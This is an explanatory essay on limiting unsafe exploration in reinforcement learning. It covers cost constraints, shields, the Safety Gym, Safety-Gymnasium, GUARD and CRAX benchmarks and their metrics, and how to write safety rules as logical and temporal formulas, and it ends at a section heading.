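# Using written safety rules to limit dangerous exploration in reinforcement learning

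## Why learning by trial is dangerous, and how a written rule can help

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it is doing, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. Nobody has to show it the right behaviour, which makes the method attractive for robots and vehicles, whose behaviour is often easier to score than to program. But some of the trials do harm. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test tasks, gives the example of a robot arm that may flail at random at the start of training and hit a person nearby. Unsafe exploration means harmful actions that an agent takes during training because it is still learning what they do. People often know about such dangers beforehand and can write them into a logical rule that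 a computer can check. How much harm the rule prevents depends largely on where in the training process it is applied.

### A robot, a bridge and a slippery floor

*System III* (Barez, Hasanbeig and Abbate, 2023) presents a method that rewards an agent for obeying a written rule, and illustrates it with a robot on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The robot starts at the bottom left. To reach its target cell, it must cross a bridge with unsafe cells around it. The *state* is the cell the robot occupies, and the *actions* are to move left, right, up or down, or to stay. The floor is slippery, so an action has its intended effect with probability 0.85. Otherwise, the robot ends up in a random cell of its neighbourhood, possibly the one it is already in.

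Suppose the *reward* is 1 on reaching the target and 0 everywhere else. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one attempt from start to finish. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It is usually a neural network that takes in the state and gives a probability for each action. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such tasks. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

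At the start the policy is close to random, so the robot wanders. Trying actions to find out what they lead to is called *exploration*, and without it the robot would never find the target.

### Why the accidents come first

If the designer adds a reward of −1 for entering an unsafe cell, the penalty has no effect on training until the robot has entered one. This is because a typical training algorithm runs the policy for a while, adds up the rewards the robot received after each action, and shifts the probabilities towards the actions with higher totals.

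*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) states that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent (one that learns no model of how the world responds to its actions) avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. Because a neural network generalizes from one hazard to others that resemble it, the robot does not have to fall off every edge of the bridge to learn to avoid them, but it does have to fall off at least one.

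A handful of accidents may not be enough to teach an agent to avoid them, even when each one is penalized. Saunders and colleagues tested this on three Atari games, where they defined certain events as catastrophes, such as letting the paddle in Pong get close to the bottom of the screen. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Other agents received a penalty for every catastrophe, and in two of the games the researchers made it larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games.

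In Pong, the agent kept attempting catastrophic actions because continued training made it forget what it had learned about avoiding them. After it had mastered the game, the probability its network assigned to a catastrophic action kept drifting between about one in a billion and 0.3. With ordinary training still running, the agent attempted about 0.012 catastrophes per episode. That rate fell to 0.003 when the researchers stopped training, and to zero when they also made the agent always take its most probable action.

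In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei reach a similar conclusion about standard model-free methods without a replay buffer, which stores past experience for reuse in training. They write that such agents "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". A buffer may help, but in the Atari experiments the Space Invaders agent had one and still kept shooting its own barriers. That is a weak test, because the algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not outweigh the points available.

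A test of the finished agent can therefore miss most of the harm done during training. Suppose the grid robot trains for 10,000 episodes on a dry floor, where every action has its intended effect. It enters an unsafe cell in 3,000 of the first 5,000 episodes and in none of the rest. A test of the final policy would find no accidents, even though 3,000 happened during training. Such accidents do no harm in a simulator, and Ray and colleagues note that most of reinforcement learning's successes have come from simulators. They expect this to change for tasks that centre on dealing with people, because people are hard to simulate well enough.

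### A limit on expected cost

Before anyone can reduce the harm, someone has to say how much of it is too much. The usual way is to take harm out of the reward and count it separately. A *cost* signal is 1 on an unsafe step and 0 on any other, and a constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with such a signal and a limit on it. In the form that Ray and colleagues use, the problem is

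$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

Here π is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step t, T is the last step of the episode, and 𝔼 is the average over the episodes the policy could produce. The designer chooses d, the cost limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with several kinds of cost, each with its own limit, and with a discount factor that makes later steps count for less.

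A fixed penalty in the reward may not prevent dangerous behavior. In OpenAI's example, a car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be the best policy. With a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues add that nobody can work out the right fine from the desired level of safety before running the algorithm.

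The definition restricts only the policy that training produces, not the policies used along the way. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the framework describes which policies are acceptable but does not by itself give a method for exploring within the limit. An algorithm could therefore break the limit in every episode of training and still return a perfect solution.

The limit d still allows some unsafe steps, and the best policy will often use the full allowance. Suppose the robot can choose between a quick route with two unsafe steps on average and a slow route with none, and d is 0.5 unsafe steps per episode on average. If the quick route has the higher return, the best policy takes it in one episode out of four. Kushwaha and colleagues note that an optimal policy may have to choose at random in this way to meet its limits exactly.

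### Rules that must hold at every step

Whether a budget is tolerable depends on the harm. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. A policy with 25 unsafe steps in every episode meets that limit, and so does a policy with none in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth. Kushwaha and colleagues list cases in which an average is the wrong measure: a car's distance from the nearest obstacle, a drone's altitude band, and the torque on a robot's joint, where exceeding the maximum once can ruin the hardware. In these cases, the cost must be certain to stay at zero on every step.

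Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common ways of writing a safety requirement. One of them lies between the budget and the absolute rule. It is the joint chance constraint, which caps the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step at all. A simple inequality connects it to expected cost:

$$P(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}] .$$

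A limit of 0.01 on the expected cost guarantees that at most one episode in a hundred contains an unsafe step. A limit of 25 gives no such guarantee, because a probability can never exceed 1. A low probability of failure does not guarantee a low expected cost, however. A policy that fails in only one episode in a hundred, but then stays in the hazard for 300 steps, has an expected cost of 3. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a work on humanoid and aerial robots, proves the same one-way relation for a suitably chosen cost, with a small correction when later steps count for less.

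Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) argue in *RECREG* that constrained Markov decision processes cannot guarantee that unsafe events never occur, because they enforce safety only on average. This objection holds whenever the limit on average cost, d, is above zero. It does not apply at d = 0, at least for the final policy, because costs are never negative and so can average zero only if they are all zero.

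An absolute rule can also make a task impossible, as it does in the slippery grid. Suppose the bridge is one cell wide and a slip, which has probability 0.15, is equally likely to leave the robot in its own cell or any of the four adjacent ones. Two of these five cells are unsafe, so the probability of an accident at each step on the bridge is 0.15 × 2/5, or 0.06. Over five steps, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.94⁵, about 27%. A rule that requires the robot to avoid unsafe cells with certainty therefore forbids the bridge, and the robot never reaches its target. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) write in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that when no action meets the requirement, the practical solution is to lower it if possible. In the grid, this would mean accepting some stated probability of an accident.

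### What a written rule adds

A symbolic constraint, φ, is a safety rule in the form of a logical formula over named features of the state. For the grid robot, Barez and colleagues use a minimum distance, lb, from every unsafe cell:

$$\varphi(s) = \forall i:\ lb \le \lVert s - \textit{unsafe}_i \rVert .$$

They also give a rule that requires either keeping a minimum distance from an object or, if closer, staying below a speed limit.

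A formula of this kind may have exactly the same content as a cost signal, with cost 1 whenever φ is false, but it can be used earlier. The cost signal arrives only after the robot has entered the cell, whereas anyone who has the formula and the positions of the unsafe cells can evaluate a state before it happens, even before the first trial. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a related distinction between explicit constraints, which have a closed formula that a program can check numerically, and implicit ones, which the system must learn a function to check. Learning that function requires examples, and an agent on its own gets them by having accidents.

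Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) that exploration can avoid every undesirable state only by drawing on external knowledge. A formula is a compact way to supply that knowledge in a form that other people can read and dispute.

A written rule is also limited by what its author knows. Ray and colleagues report the standard criticism that hand-written specifications leave out hazards or accidentally encourage some other harmful behaviour. If whoever wrote the grid rule overlooked an unsafe cell, φ is true there and the robot can enter it without breaking any rule. The rule can also be written down incorrectly. In one place Barez and colleagues print the grid rule with the inequality reversed, so that it requires the robot to stay close to every unsafe cell. A program would follow the reversed rule as written, although a human reader corrects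 it without noticing.

### Where the rule can act

A designer can put the rule in three places.

- **Training loss.** The loss is the quantity that training makes small, and the designer adds a regulariser to it, a term that grows as the network's output departs from the rule.
- **Reward.** The agent receives extra reward for steps that satisfy the rule, or loses reward for steps that break it.
- **Choice of action.** A shield checks each action that the policy proposes and blocks, replaces or reweights it before the robot takes it, while the agent, as *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, goes on learning.

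Only the last of these can prevent the first accident. A rule in the loss or the reward works by changing the network's weights, and the robot makes its first moves before any such change. A designer could train the network on the rule before the first trial, since learning from the formula requires no accidents. This should make the first accident less likely but would not rule it out, because a network that outputs probabilities seldom gives an unsafe action a probability of exactly zero. For the same reason, a rule in the loss or the reward makes later accidents rarer but does not rule them out.

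The Atari experiments fit this division. Besides the penalised agents, Saunders and colleagues trained agents whose catastrophic actions a human blocked for the first few hours. A classifier trained to imitate the human then took over. These agents caused no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where agents could die in more varied ways, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001. The learned classifier sometimes missed a fatal action there, a weakness that a written formula avoids if its author has covered the danger.

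To block dangerous actions in time, a shield needs a way to predict their consequences as well as a rule. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, so a shield that intervenes only at the last metre is too late. The shield therefore needs at least a rough model of how the car moves. Similarly, Goodall and Belardinelli say that their own system guarantees safety from the start of training only in the mode that assumes full knowledge of how actions change the state.

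## Measuring safety during training with Safety Gym

Finding out which of the three places suits a rule best requires experiments that count the harm done while the agent is still learning. Ray and colleagues observed in 2019 that methods for safe exploration were hard to compare because papers used different environments and scoring procedures. To address this, they introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. OpenAI illustrated the aim with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without experiencing any.

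### Robots, tasks and hazards

Each task puts one of three robots in a cluttered arena, where it has a job to do and things to avoid. *Point* moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. *Car* has two independently driven wheels, so it must coordinate both even to drive straight. *Doggo* has four legs with three controls each, and the agent must learn to walk as well as steer.

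Safety Gym also has three tasks. In *Goal*, the robot drives to a marked area, which moves to a new place as soon as the robot reaches it. In *Button*, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit. In *Push*, it moves a box into a marked area. The reward includes a bonus for getting closer, so the agent does not have to find the goal by luck.

Five kinds of object or area can be unsafe:

- **Hazards** are circles on the floor. Nothing stops the robot from driving through them, but it incurs a cost while inside.
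- **Vases** are fragile blocks that the robot must not touch or move.
- **Pillars** are fixed obstacles.
- **Gremlins** are moving objects, and the robot has to keep out of their path.
- **Buttons** are unsafe when they are not the lit one, so the same object can be the target at one moment and forbidden at the next.

Every combination of robot and job comes in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, so it shows whether an algorithm can learn the job at all. Level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. That makes 18 environments with a safety constraint and nine without. The simulator redraws the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorise one safe path. A written rule that listed forbidden coordinates would likewise be out of date after one episode, but one that set a minimum distance from any hazard would apply in every layout.

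Safety Gym combines all kinds of unsafe events into a single cost of 0 or 1. Anyone writing a rule for these tasks has to check what the cost covers, because not every fragile-looking object counts. Goal at level 1 contains one vase that the robot can hit without incurring a cost, and Push at level 1 contains one pillar that it can hit in the same way. In the Goal environment, a rule to keep away from all vases would restrict the robot without lowering its measured cost.

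### What the agent senses

The agent senses the robot's own motion, such as its acceleration and speed, and detects other objects through simulated lidar rather than seeing the arena from above. Real lidar measures distance with laser light. By default, Safety Gym uses an imitation called *pseudo-lidar*, which Ray and colleagues found worked better for some types of object. The program goes through all objects of one kind and fills in a reading for the direction of each one.

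Each lidar detects one kind of object. In Safety-Gymnasium, the suite's successor, each lidar gives 16 readings between 0 and 1 and has a maximum distance of 3, according to the documentation. At level 1 of Goal, the agent therefore receives 48 lidar readings: 16 for the goal, 16 for hazards and 16 for vases.

Safety Gym's simulated sensor distinguishes hazards from vases, so the agent doesn't have to work that out as it would with a real sensor. But the sensor gives less information about position than a map would. If the 16 directions divide the circle evenly, each covers 22.5 degrees, and two hazards in the same direction share one number, so the agent cannot recover both positions.

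### Three numbers for each training run

Under the limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, Ray and colleagues record three quantities. The *final return*, $J_r$, is the average return per episode at the end of training. The *final cost*, $J_c$, is the average cost per episode at the same point. The *cost rate* covers the whole run:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{sum of all costs during training}}{\text{number of training steps}} .$$

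The target is an average cost of 25 per episode during training, which gives a cost rate of 25/1,000, or 0.025. This target would be lenient for a physical robot. Point and Car train for 10 million steps, so a run that only just meets it contains 250,000 unsafe steps.

Returns and costs differ a good deal between environments, so before averaging over them Ray and colleagues divide by the results of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that here receives the reward and no information about cost. With d = 25, the normalised scores are

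$$\bar J_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \bar M_c = \frac{\max(0,\ J_c - d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d}, \qquad \bar\rho_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}} .$$

The full definition uses a tiny positive number as the denominator for the violation if PPO meets the limit. Suppose PPO ends with a return of 20, a cost of 125 and a cost rate of 0.1, and another agent ends with 10, 27 and 0.03. The second agent's normalised return is 0.5, its violation is 2/100, or 0.02, and its normalised cost rate is 0.3.

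The violation score is easy to misread. A score of 0.02 means that the agent's excess over the limit is 2% of PPO's excess, but the agent's cost in this example is 8% above the limit. Final costs of 5 and 25 both score zero. Runs below the limit don't offset runs above it, so random variation alone pushes the average score slightly above zero.

Under the ranking rules, any agent that breaks the limit at the end of training ranks below any agent that meets it. If two agents meet it after equally long training, one ranks above the other if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the remaining measure.

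### How a long run hides early harm

Cost rate measures unsafe exploration because it covers every training step, including early mistakes that a test of the finished policy misses. Ray and colleagues prefer it to total cost because it allows some comparison between runs of different lengths. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, since a much longer run can "average away" what went wrong at the start.

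The effect can be large. Suppose an agent takes 100 unsafe steps per episode in its first 1,000 episodes and 10 per episode after that. Its cost rate is 0.1 after 1,000 episodes, which is four times the target. The rate falls to 0.019 after 10,000 episodes, which meets the target, and to 0.011 after 100,000. All three rates include the same 100,000 unsafe steps from the first 1,000 episodes.

Because the cost rate is averaged over all of training, it can obscure the main benefit expected of written rules, which is preventing harm before the agent has learned anything. Suppose a shield removes all the unsafe steps in the first 1,000 episodes and changes nothing later. In a run of 10,000 episodes, the cost rate falls by more than half, from 0.019 to 0.009. In a run of 100,000 episodes, it falls only from 0.0109 to 0.0099, and a reader could easily conclude that the shield is nearly useless.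 Total cost, or a curve of cost over time, would show the same benefit in both runs, so it seems sensible to report one of these alongside the rate.

Like the cost limit, the cost rate does not show whether a run swings between safe and unsafe episodes, though Ray and colleagues consider an unstable run clearly less desirable than a steady one.

### The 2019 baselines

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on all 18 constrained environments, training each algorithm three times per environment with different random seeds. Two algorithms, PPO and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), ignore cost. The Lagrangian versions of both add a penalty on cost, which rises during training when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) instead calculates a new penalty from scratch at every update.

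| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate | Return, level 1 | Return, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 1.127 | 1.061 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.354 | 0.126 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.509 | 0.153 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.946 | 0.621 |

The first three columns of scores are averages over all 18 environments. The Lagrangian methods came close to the cost limit but lost two thirds or more of the return. CPO kept most of the return but on average still had 59% of PPO's excess cost. This surprised Ray and colleagues, because the paper that introduced CPO had reported the opposite ordering. They attributed the result to approximation errors in CPO and inferred that the new environments were harder than those on which CPO had previously been tested.

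Even the methods that ended near the cost limit had about a quarter of PPO's cost rate, so their agents still did a fair amount of harm during training. This is roughly what one would expect of algorithms that learn about danger only from the cost signal.

Safety required giving up much more return at level 2, where TRPO-Lagrangian's return dropped from 0.509 to 0.153. Its normalised cost rate also fell, from 0.336 to 0.195, but this doesn't necessarily mean the agent was safer. The normalised rate is divided by PPO's cost rate, which is higher at level 2 because PPO runs into far more unsafe elements there. For example, an agent with a constant cost rate of 0.025 would score 0.5 where PPO's rate is 0.05, and 0.125 where PPO's rate is 0.2.

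These figures are a historical reference point. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and warned that the results do not show the best each algorithm can do. The averages also include Doggo, a robot that was hard to train to walk safely with the constrained methods.

### Safety-Gymnasium and GUARD

Safety Gym relied on mujoco-py, software that was not maintained after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite without it. It kept the three robots, adjusting Point and Car to stop them from oscillating, and added others, including a racing car and a four-legged "ant". It also added tasks with a speed limit, tasks with several agents, tasks in which the agent sees only camera images, and a library of 16 algorithms.

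Their scores divide cost by the limit of 25 per episode, so they can't be compared directly with scores that divide by PPO's cost. A score of 1.00 means a cost of exactly 25. On level 1 of Goal with the Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian had 72% of PPO's return and a cost score of 0.91, just within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian had 47% of PPO's return and a cost score of 1.50, or 37.5 per episode. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 14 of the 20 navigation tasks in their results. The tables don't include cost rates, so readers can't tell how much harm an agent did before reaching its score.

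Ji and colleagues also ran the same algorithms in different teams' code, and this comparison is perhaps more instructive than the ranking. Their own version of PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit by half on the Point robot's Goal task, as above, while OpenAI's version stayed within the limit, at 0.77, and earned a higher return (0.66). A new method that beats PPO-Lagrangian by a similar margin may therefore only be better than one implementation of it.

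Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) extended Safety Gym in *GUARD* by adding drones, robot arms and "ghosts", which are hazards that move towards the robot. They set the target cost at zero, but CPO and a variant of it had difficulty reaching zero violations, as did the Lagrangian methods.

GUARD also includes methods that correct each action before the robot takes it. Agents using these methods spend the first third of training with no safety constraint while they learn which actions need correcting. The cost rate matters here because the final cost would not reflect that unconstrained period. Zhao and colleagues report the cost rate, normalised by TRPO's. The correcting methods worked for simple robots, but agents controlling complex ones such as the ant had difficulty learning safe behaviour.

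### CRAX and the current state of the baselines

The most recent suite is *CRAX* (June 2026), in which Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues moved both the simulation and the training onto graphics processors. On the tasks they compared, Safety-Gymnasium levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, while CRAX peaked at 340,000 to about a million. They estimate that their full set of experiments, which took two weeks, would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

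The speed allowed longer training runs (500 million steps each) and more seeds (ten). The suite has eight tasks, each at three levels. Some are based on tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, and others are new, such as walking under a low ceiling or without letting certain feet touch the ground.

The table counts results over the 24 combinations of task and level, at d = 25. A method "wins" if it has the highest reward among the methods whose final cost is below the limit.

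| Algorithm | How it treats cost | Wins | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 3 of 24 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward at a fixed weight | 1 | 12 of 24 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a penalty during training | 2 | 23 of 24 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the penalty with a more responsive controller | 1 | 19 of 24 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining cost budget | 1 | 6 of 24 |
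| P3O | Increases a penalty while the agent breaks the limit | 8 | 17 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each update of the policy | 6 | 20 of 24 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 14 of 24 |

PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most reliably. Tomilin and colleagues judged P3O and FOCOPS the strongest overall, but no method was best everywhere.

Counting the tasks on which an agent stays "within the limit" ignores both how far it exceeds the limit on other tasks and whether it learns anything useful. On level 1 of Goal, FOCOPS had a cost of 25.1 and PPO had a cost of 100.4, yet both count as unsafe. PPO-Lagrangian counts as safe on the hardest version of the foot-lifting task, where its reward was 0.0.

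The ranking of the methods is also less certain than it appears. PPO has a setting that restricts how far a single update can move the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian's reward on the Push task rose from about 25 to 81 with its cost still at the limit, overtaking FOCOPS. On level 2 of Goal, FOCOPS got a reward of 73.3 within the cost limit, while unconstrained PPO got 30.0. A safety constraint shouldn't more than double the reward, so PPO was probably far from its best there, and any score that divides by PPO's return may be unreliable.

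#### Harm during training

Tomilin and colleagues measure harm during training with their own metric, *cumulative violation*. This is the amount by which the cost per episode exceeds d, or zero when the agent is within the limit, averaged over training and divided by d. If d is 25, an agent with a cost of 50 for the first half of training and zero for the second half has a cumulative violation of 0.5. With episodes of 1,000 steps, its cost rate would be 0.025, which would pass. Under cumulative violation, later good behaviour cannot cancel the early excess, though a longer run still dilutes it. However, the metric does not count harm below the limit. Ray and colleagues had rejected measures of this type because equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk, whether or not they fall under a threshold.

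Tomilin and colleagues report the measure for PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS at level 1. P3O, which had the most wins, also had the most cumulative violation on all but one task. On the task where a humanoid robot must respect a speed limit, all four ended within the cost limit, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout training, and FOCOPS barely learned to move. Ranking the four by their final policies would again leave out most of what matters to a person standing near the robot.

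#### Seeds, and comparing scores between suites

Tomilin and colleagues had 20 seeds, so they could also check how reliable smaller experiments are. The 95% confidence interval around a method's average score was about ±40% of that average with three seeds and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. The 2019 averages are less noisy than these intervals suggest because each pools 54 runs (27 for the averages over a single level), but a claim about one environment based on three seeds deserves little weight.

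Scores from different suites are not directly comparable. The navigation tasks in CRAX have denser hazards than their predecessors. In several tasks, the cost also grows with how far the robot intrudes into an unsafe area, so a total cost of 25 no longer corresponds to 25 unsafe steps. Episode lengths vary too, so a limit of 25 allows an average cost of 0.125 per step in the 200-step reaching task but 0.0125 in the 2,000-step Push task.

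None of the seven safety methods uses a written rule. The results also don't show the best that is possible in 2026, because the safety methods, apart from the fixed penalty, date from 2019 to 2022, and the comparison leaves out agents that learn a model of their environment.

### When the rule has better eyes than the baseline

A written rule creates a fairness problem that the standard protocol does not address. The grid rule of Barez and colleagues compares the robot's position with the position of every unsafe cell. Applying the same formula in Safety Gym requires the coordinates of the robot and each hazard. A researcher can read these from the simulator in a line or two of code, but the baselines have only 16 lidar readings for each kind of object.

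If the method with the rule has fewer accidents, the agent may have benefited from being told what is dangerous, which is what the experiment is meant to test. But it may instead have benefited from knowing exactly where the danger is, in which case a baseline given the same coordinates might have done as well.

The simulator computes the cost signal from exact positions for every method, but a baseline receives only a 0 or a 1, not the distance to each hazard, so the signal does not remove the difference in information between the methods.

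There is good reason to think the difference matters. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and three constrained algorithms on the same tasks, either with lidar and the other usual readings or with camera images instead. With images, every method earned less reward, and the constrained ones had more trouble staying within the limit. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images. Since the algorithms and tasks were the same, what the agent perceives can affect both scores. Replacing lidar with coordinates would change the input in the opposite direction, but the size of that change is unknown.

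Tomilin and colleagues state that their navigating robots sense goals and hazards through lidar and compass, without privileged access to positions. But OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, has an interface for model-based agents that handles coordinates as well as lidar. Whether a comparison is fair therefore depends on whether each agent received coordinates or lidar, which results tables usually omit.

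A researcher can separate the two explanations with little extra work. One way is to write the rule in terms of the lidar readings, so that it uses only information the baseline also has. This rule will be cruder but closer to what a real robot could apply, since a real robot can't read coordinates from a simulator. Another way is to give the baseline the coordinates too. If the rule still prevents accidents that the better-informed baseline has, the improvement comes from the rule itself.

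## Writing safety knowledge as a logical formula

Whoever writes a rule has to make other choices besides whether to use coordinates or lidar readings. A person can understand "Don't bump into things," but a program needs a formula that is true or false for any state the robot might be in.

### From a hazard to a formula

The person writing the rule first names the hazard, such as a robot driving into the objects around it, and then chooses *features*, which are quantities the program can measure. This example needs only one feature, the distance from the robot to each object. A *predicate* is a statement about features that is either true or false, such as "the distance to object 3 is at least 0.5 metres". The writer joins predicates with *and* (∧), *or* (∨), *not* (¬) and *if–then* (→), then tests the formula on sample states for which the right answer is already known.

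*For all* (∀) applies one predicate to every object of a kind, and a logic that can do this is a first-order logic. The grid robot's minimum-distance rule uses *for all*. Barez and colleagues use the same formula for parking between objects, each of which must be at least lb away. With three objects, the formula is equivalent to three predicates joined by *and*, but the person writing the rule does not need to know the number of objects in advance.

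Even a formula this short can be wrong. If the program measures distance between centres, a robot and an object that each have a radius of 0.25 metres touch when that distance is 0.5 metres, so lb = 0.5 permits contact. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a robot that takes safety instructions in plain English. One of the paper's safety filters accounts for the robot's size by using the radius of its base as the margin.

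Choosing the wrong feature is another easy mistake. Barez and colleagues describe a rule that keeps a car in its lane and within the speed limit, but their formula bounds the speed limit instead of the car's speed. Their rule for balancing a pole on a cart uses the same two bounds for the cart's position and the pole's angle, even though these are measured on different scales. A programmer would have to correct both formulas before using them, although a reader can guess what was intended.

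### A rule that permits slow collisions

Barez and colleagues' rule for slowing down near an object has a more serious fault. If d is the distance to the object and v is the robot's speed, the rule is

$$\varphi(s) = (lb \le d)\ \lor\ (v \le v_{\text{limit}} \land d \le ub) .$$

The paper gives no numbers, so this example uses lb = 0.5, ub = 1 and v_limit = 0.2. A robot touching the object (d = 0) at speed 0.1 fails the first bracket but meets both conditions in the second, so the formula is true. The rule therefore permits any collision at a speed of 0.2 or less.

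The condition d ≤ ub is redundant. The second bracket matters only when the first is false, which means d is below 0.5 and so also below 1. The rule therefore requires the agent either to keep its distance or to go slowly.

How to repair it depends on what the robot is for. If it never needs to come within 0.5 of the object, the rule can forbid that outright and require low speed between 0.5 and 1:

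$$\varphi_A(s) = (lb \le d)\ \land\ (d > ub \lor v \le v_{\text{limit}}) .$$

If the robot does need to get close, the author can keep the original "or" and add a small distance m, say 0.1, that the robot must always keep:

$$\varphi_B(s) = (m \le d)\ \land\ (lb \le d \lor v \le v_{\text{limit}}) .$$

Testing all three versions on the same six states gives:

| Distance | Speed | Original | Repair A | Repair B |
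|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | true | true | true |
| 0.75 | 1 | true | false | true |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | true | true | true |
| 0.3 | 1 | false | false | false |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | true | false | true |
| 0 | 0.1 | true | false | false |

The last row shows the slow collision, which both repairs remove. The repairs give different answers for driving fast at 0.75 and moving slowly at 0.3, and only someone who knows the robot's job can tell which answers are right.

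Feng and colleagues' system resembles repair B. Their robot complies with a vague instruction such as "be extra careful near stairs" if it is far enough from the stairs or moving slowly enough. A separate rule against hitting obstacles also applies, so a collision at low speed still breaks the rules.

A state can also satisfy a rule when the robot is about to break it. At a distance of 1.01 and a speed of 1, repair A is true, but it will be false a moment later unless the robot can brake almost instantly. Testing a rule on short sequences of states as well as single ones helps catch such cases.

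### Rules about order and timing

Some hazards depend on the order of events, and a formula about a single state cannot express them. *Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, adds operators for this:

- **X p** means that p is true at the next step.
- **F p** means that p is true now or at some later step.
- **G p** means that p is true now and at every later step.
- **p U q** means that q is true at some point and p is true until then.

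*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this logic to test household robots controlled by language models. Some of its rules are *state invariants*, which forbid a kind of state at all times, such as liquid near electronics. Others are *ordering constraints*, such as G(on → F off), which means that whenever the stove is on, someone must eventually turn it off.

No finite recording can prove that the robot broke the stove rule, because however long the stove stays on, the robot might still turn it off later. Goodall and Belardinelli work with rules for which every violation has a *bad prefix*, a finite beginning after which the rule is broken no matter what follows. Adding a deadline for turning off the stove makes the stove rule a rule of this kind.

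Goodall and Belardinelli use a deadline in the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. After picking up a diver, the submarine must surface within 30 steps:

$$G(\textit{diver} \rightarrow F^{\le 30}\, \textit{surface}) .$$

A *finite automaton* can track this rule. It has a fixed list of states and moves between them at each step according to which predicates are true. Here it starts in an idle state. When the submarine picks up a diver, the automaton moves to "30 steps left" and then counts down to 1. If the submarine surfaces in time, the automaton returns to idle. If not, it moves to a "violated" state.

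The idle state and the 30 countdown states make 31 states, or 32 with the violated state. Goodall and Belardinelli give both totals in different places. A second diver doesn't need a separate countdown, because surfacing in time for the first diver also meets the second diver's deadline.

The program also needs a *labelling function* to determine which predicates are true in each state of the game. For instance, the programmer has to decide whether "diver" means that the submarine has just picked one up or that it has one on board. Under the second meaning, a submarine that surfaces and dives again with a diver still on board starts a new countdown. The unit of time also matters, because one step in these experiments covers four frames of the game. Counting the deadline in frames instead of steps would make it four times too strict.

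It is easy to be wrong by one step. Another of the Seaquest rules lets the submarine surface only if it is carrying a diver. Goodall and Belardinelli evidently want this to apply once the submarine has left the surface, and write

$$G\big((\textit{surface} \land X\,\neg\textit{surface}) \rightarrow G(\textit{surface} \rightarrow \textit{diver})\big) .$$

Under a literal reading, the second G takes effect at the last step on the surface instead of the first step below it. A submarine that starts the game at the surface without a diver would therefore break the rule on its first dive. Adding an X before the second G fixes this. The paper's program probably does not apply the literal version, since even an agent trained without a safety rule had a low violation rate.

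### Adding the automaton's state to the agent's state

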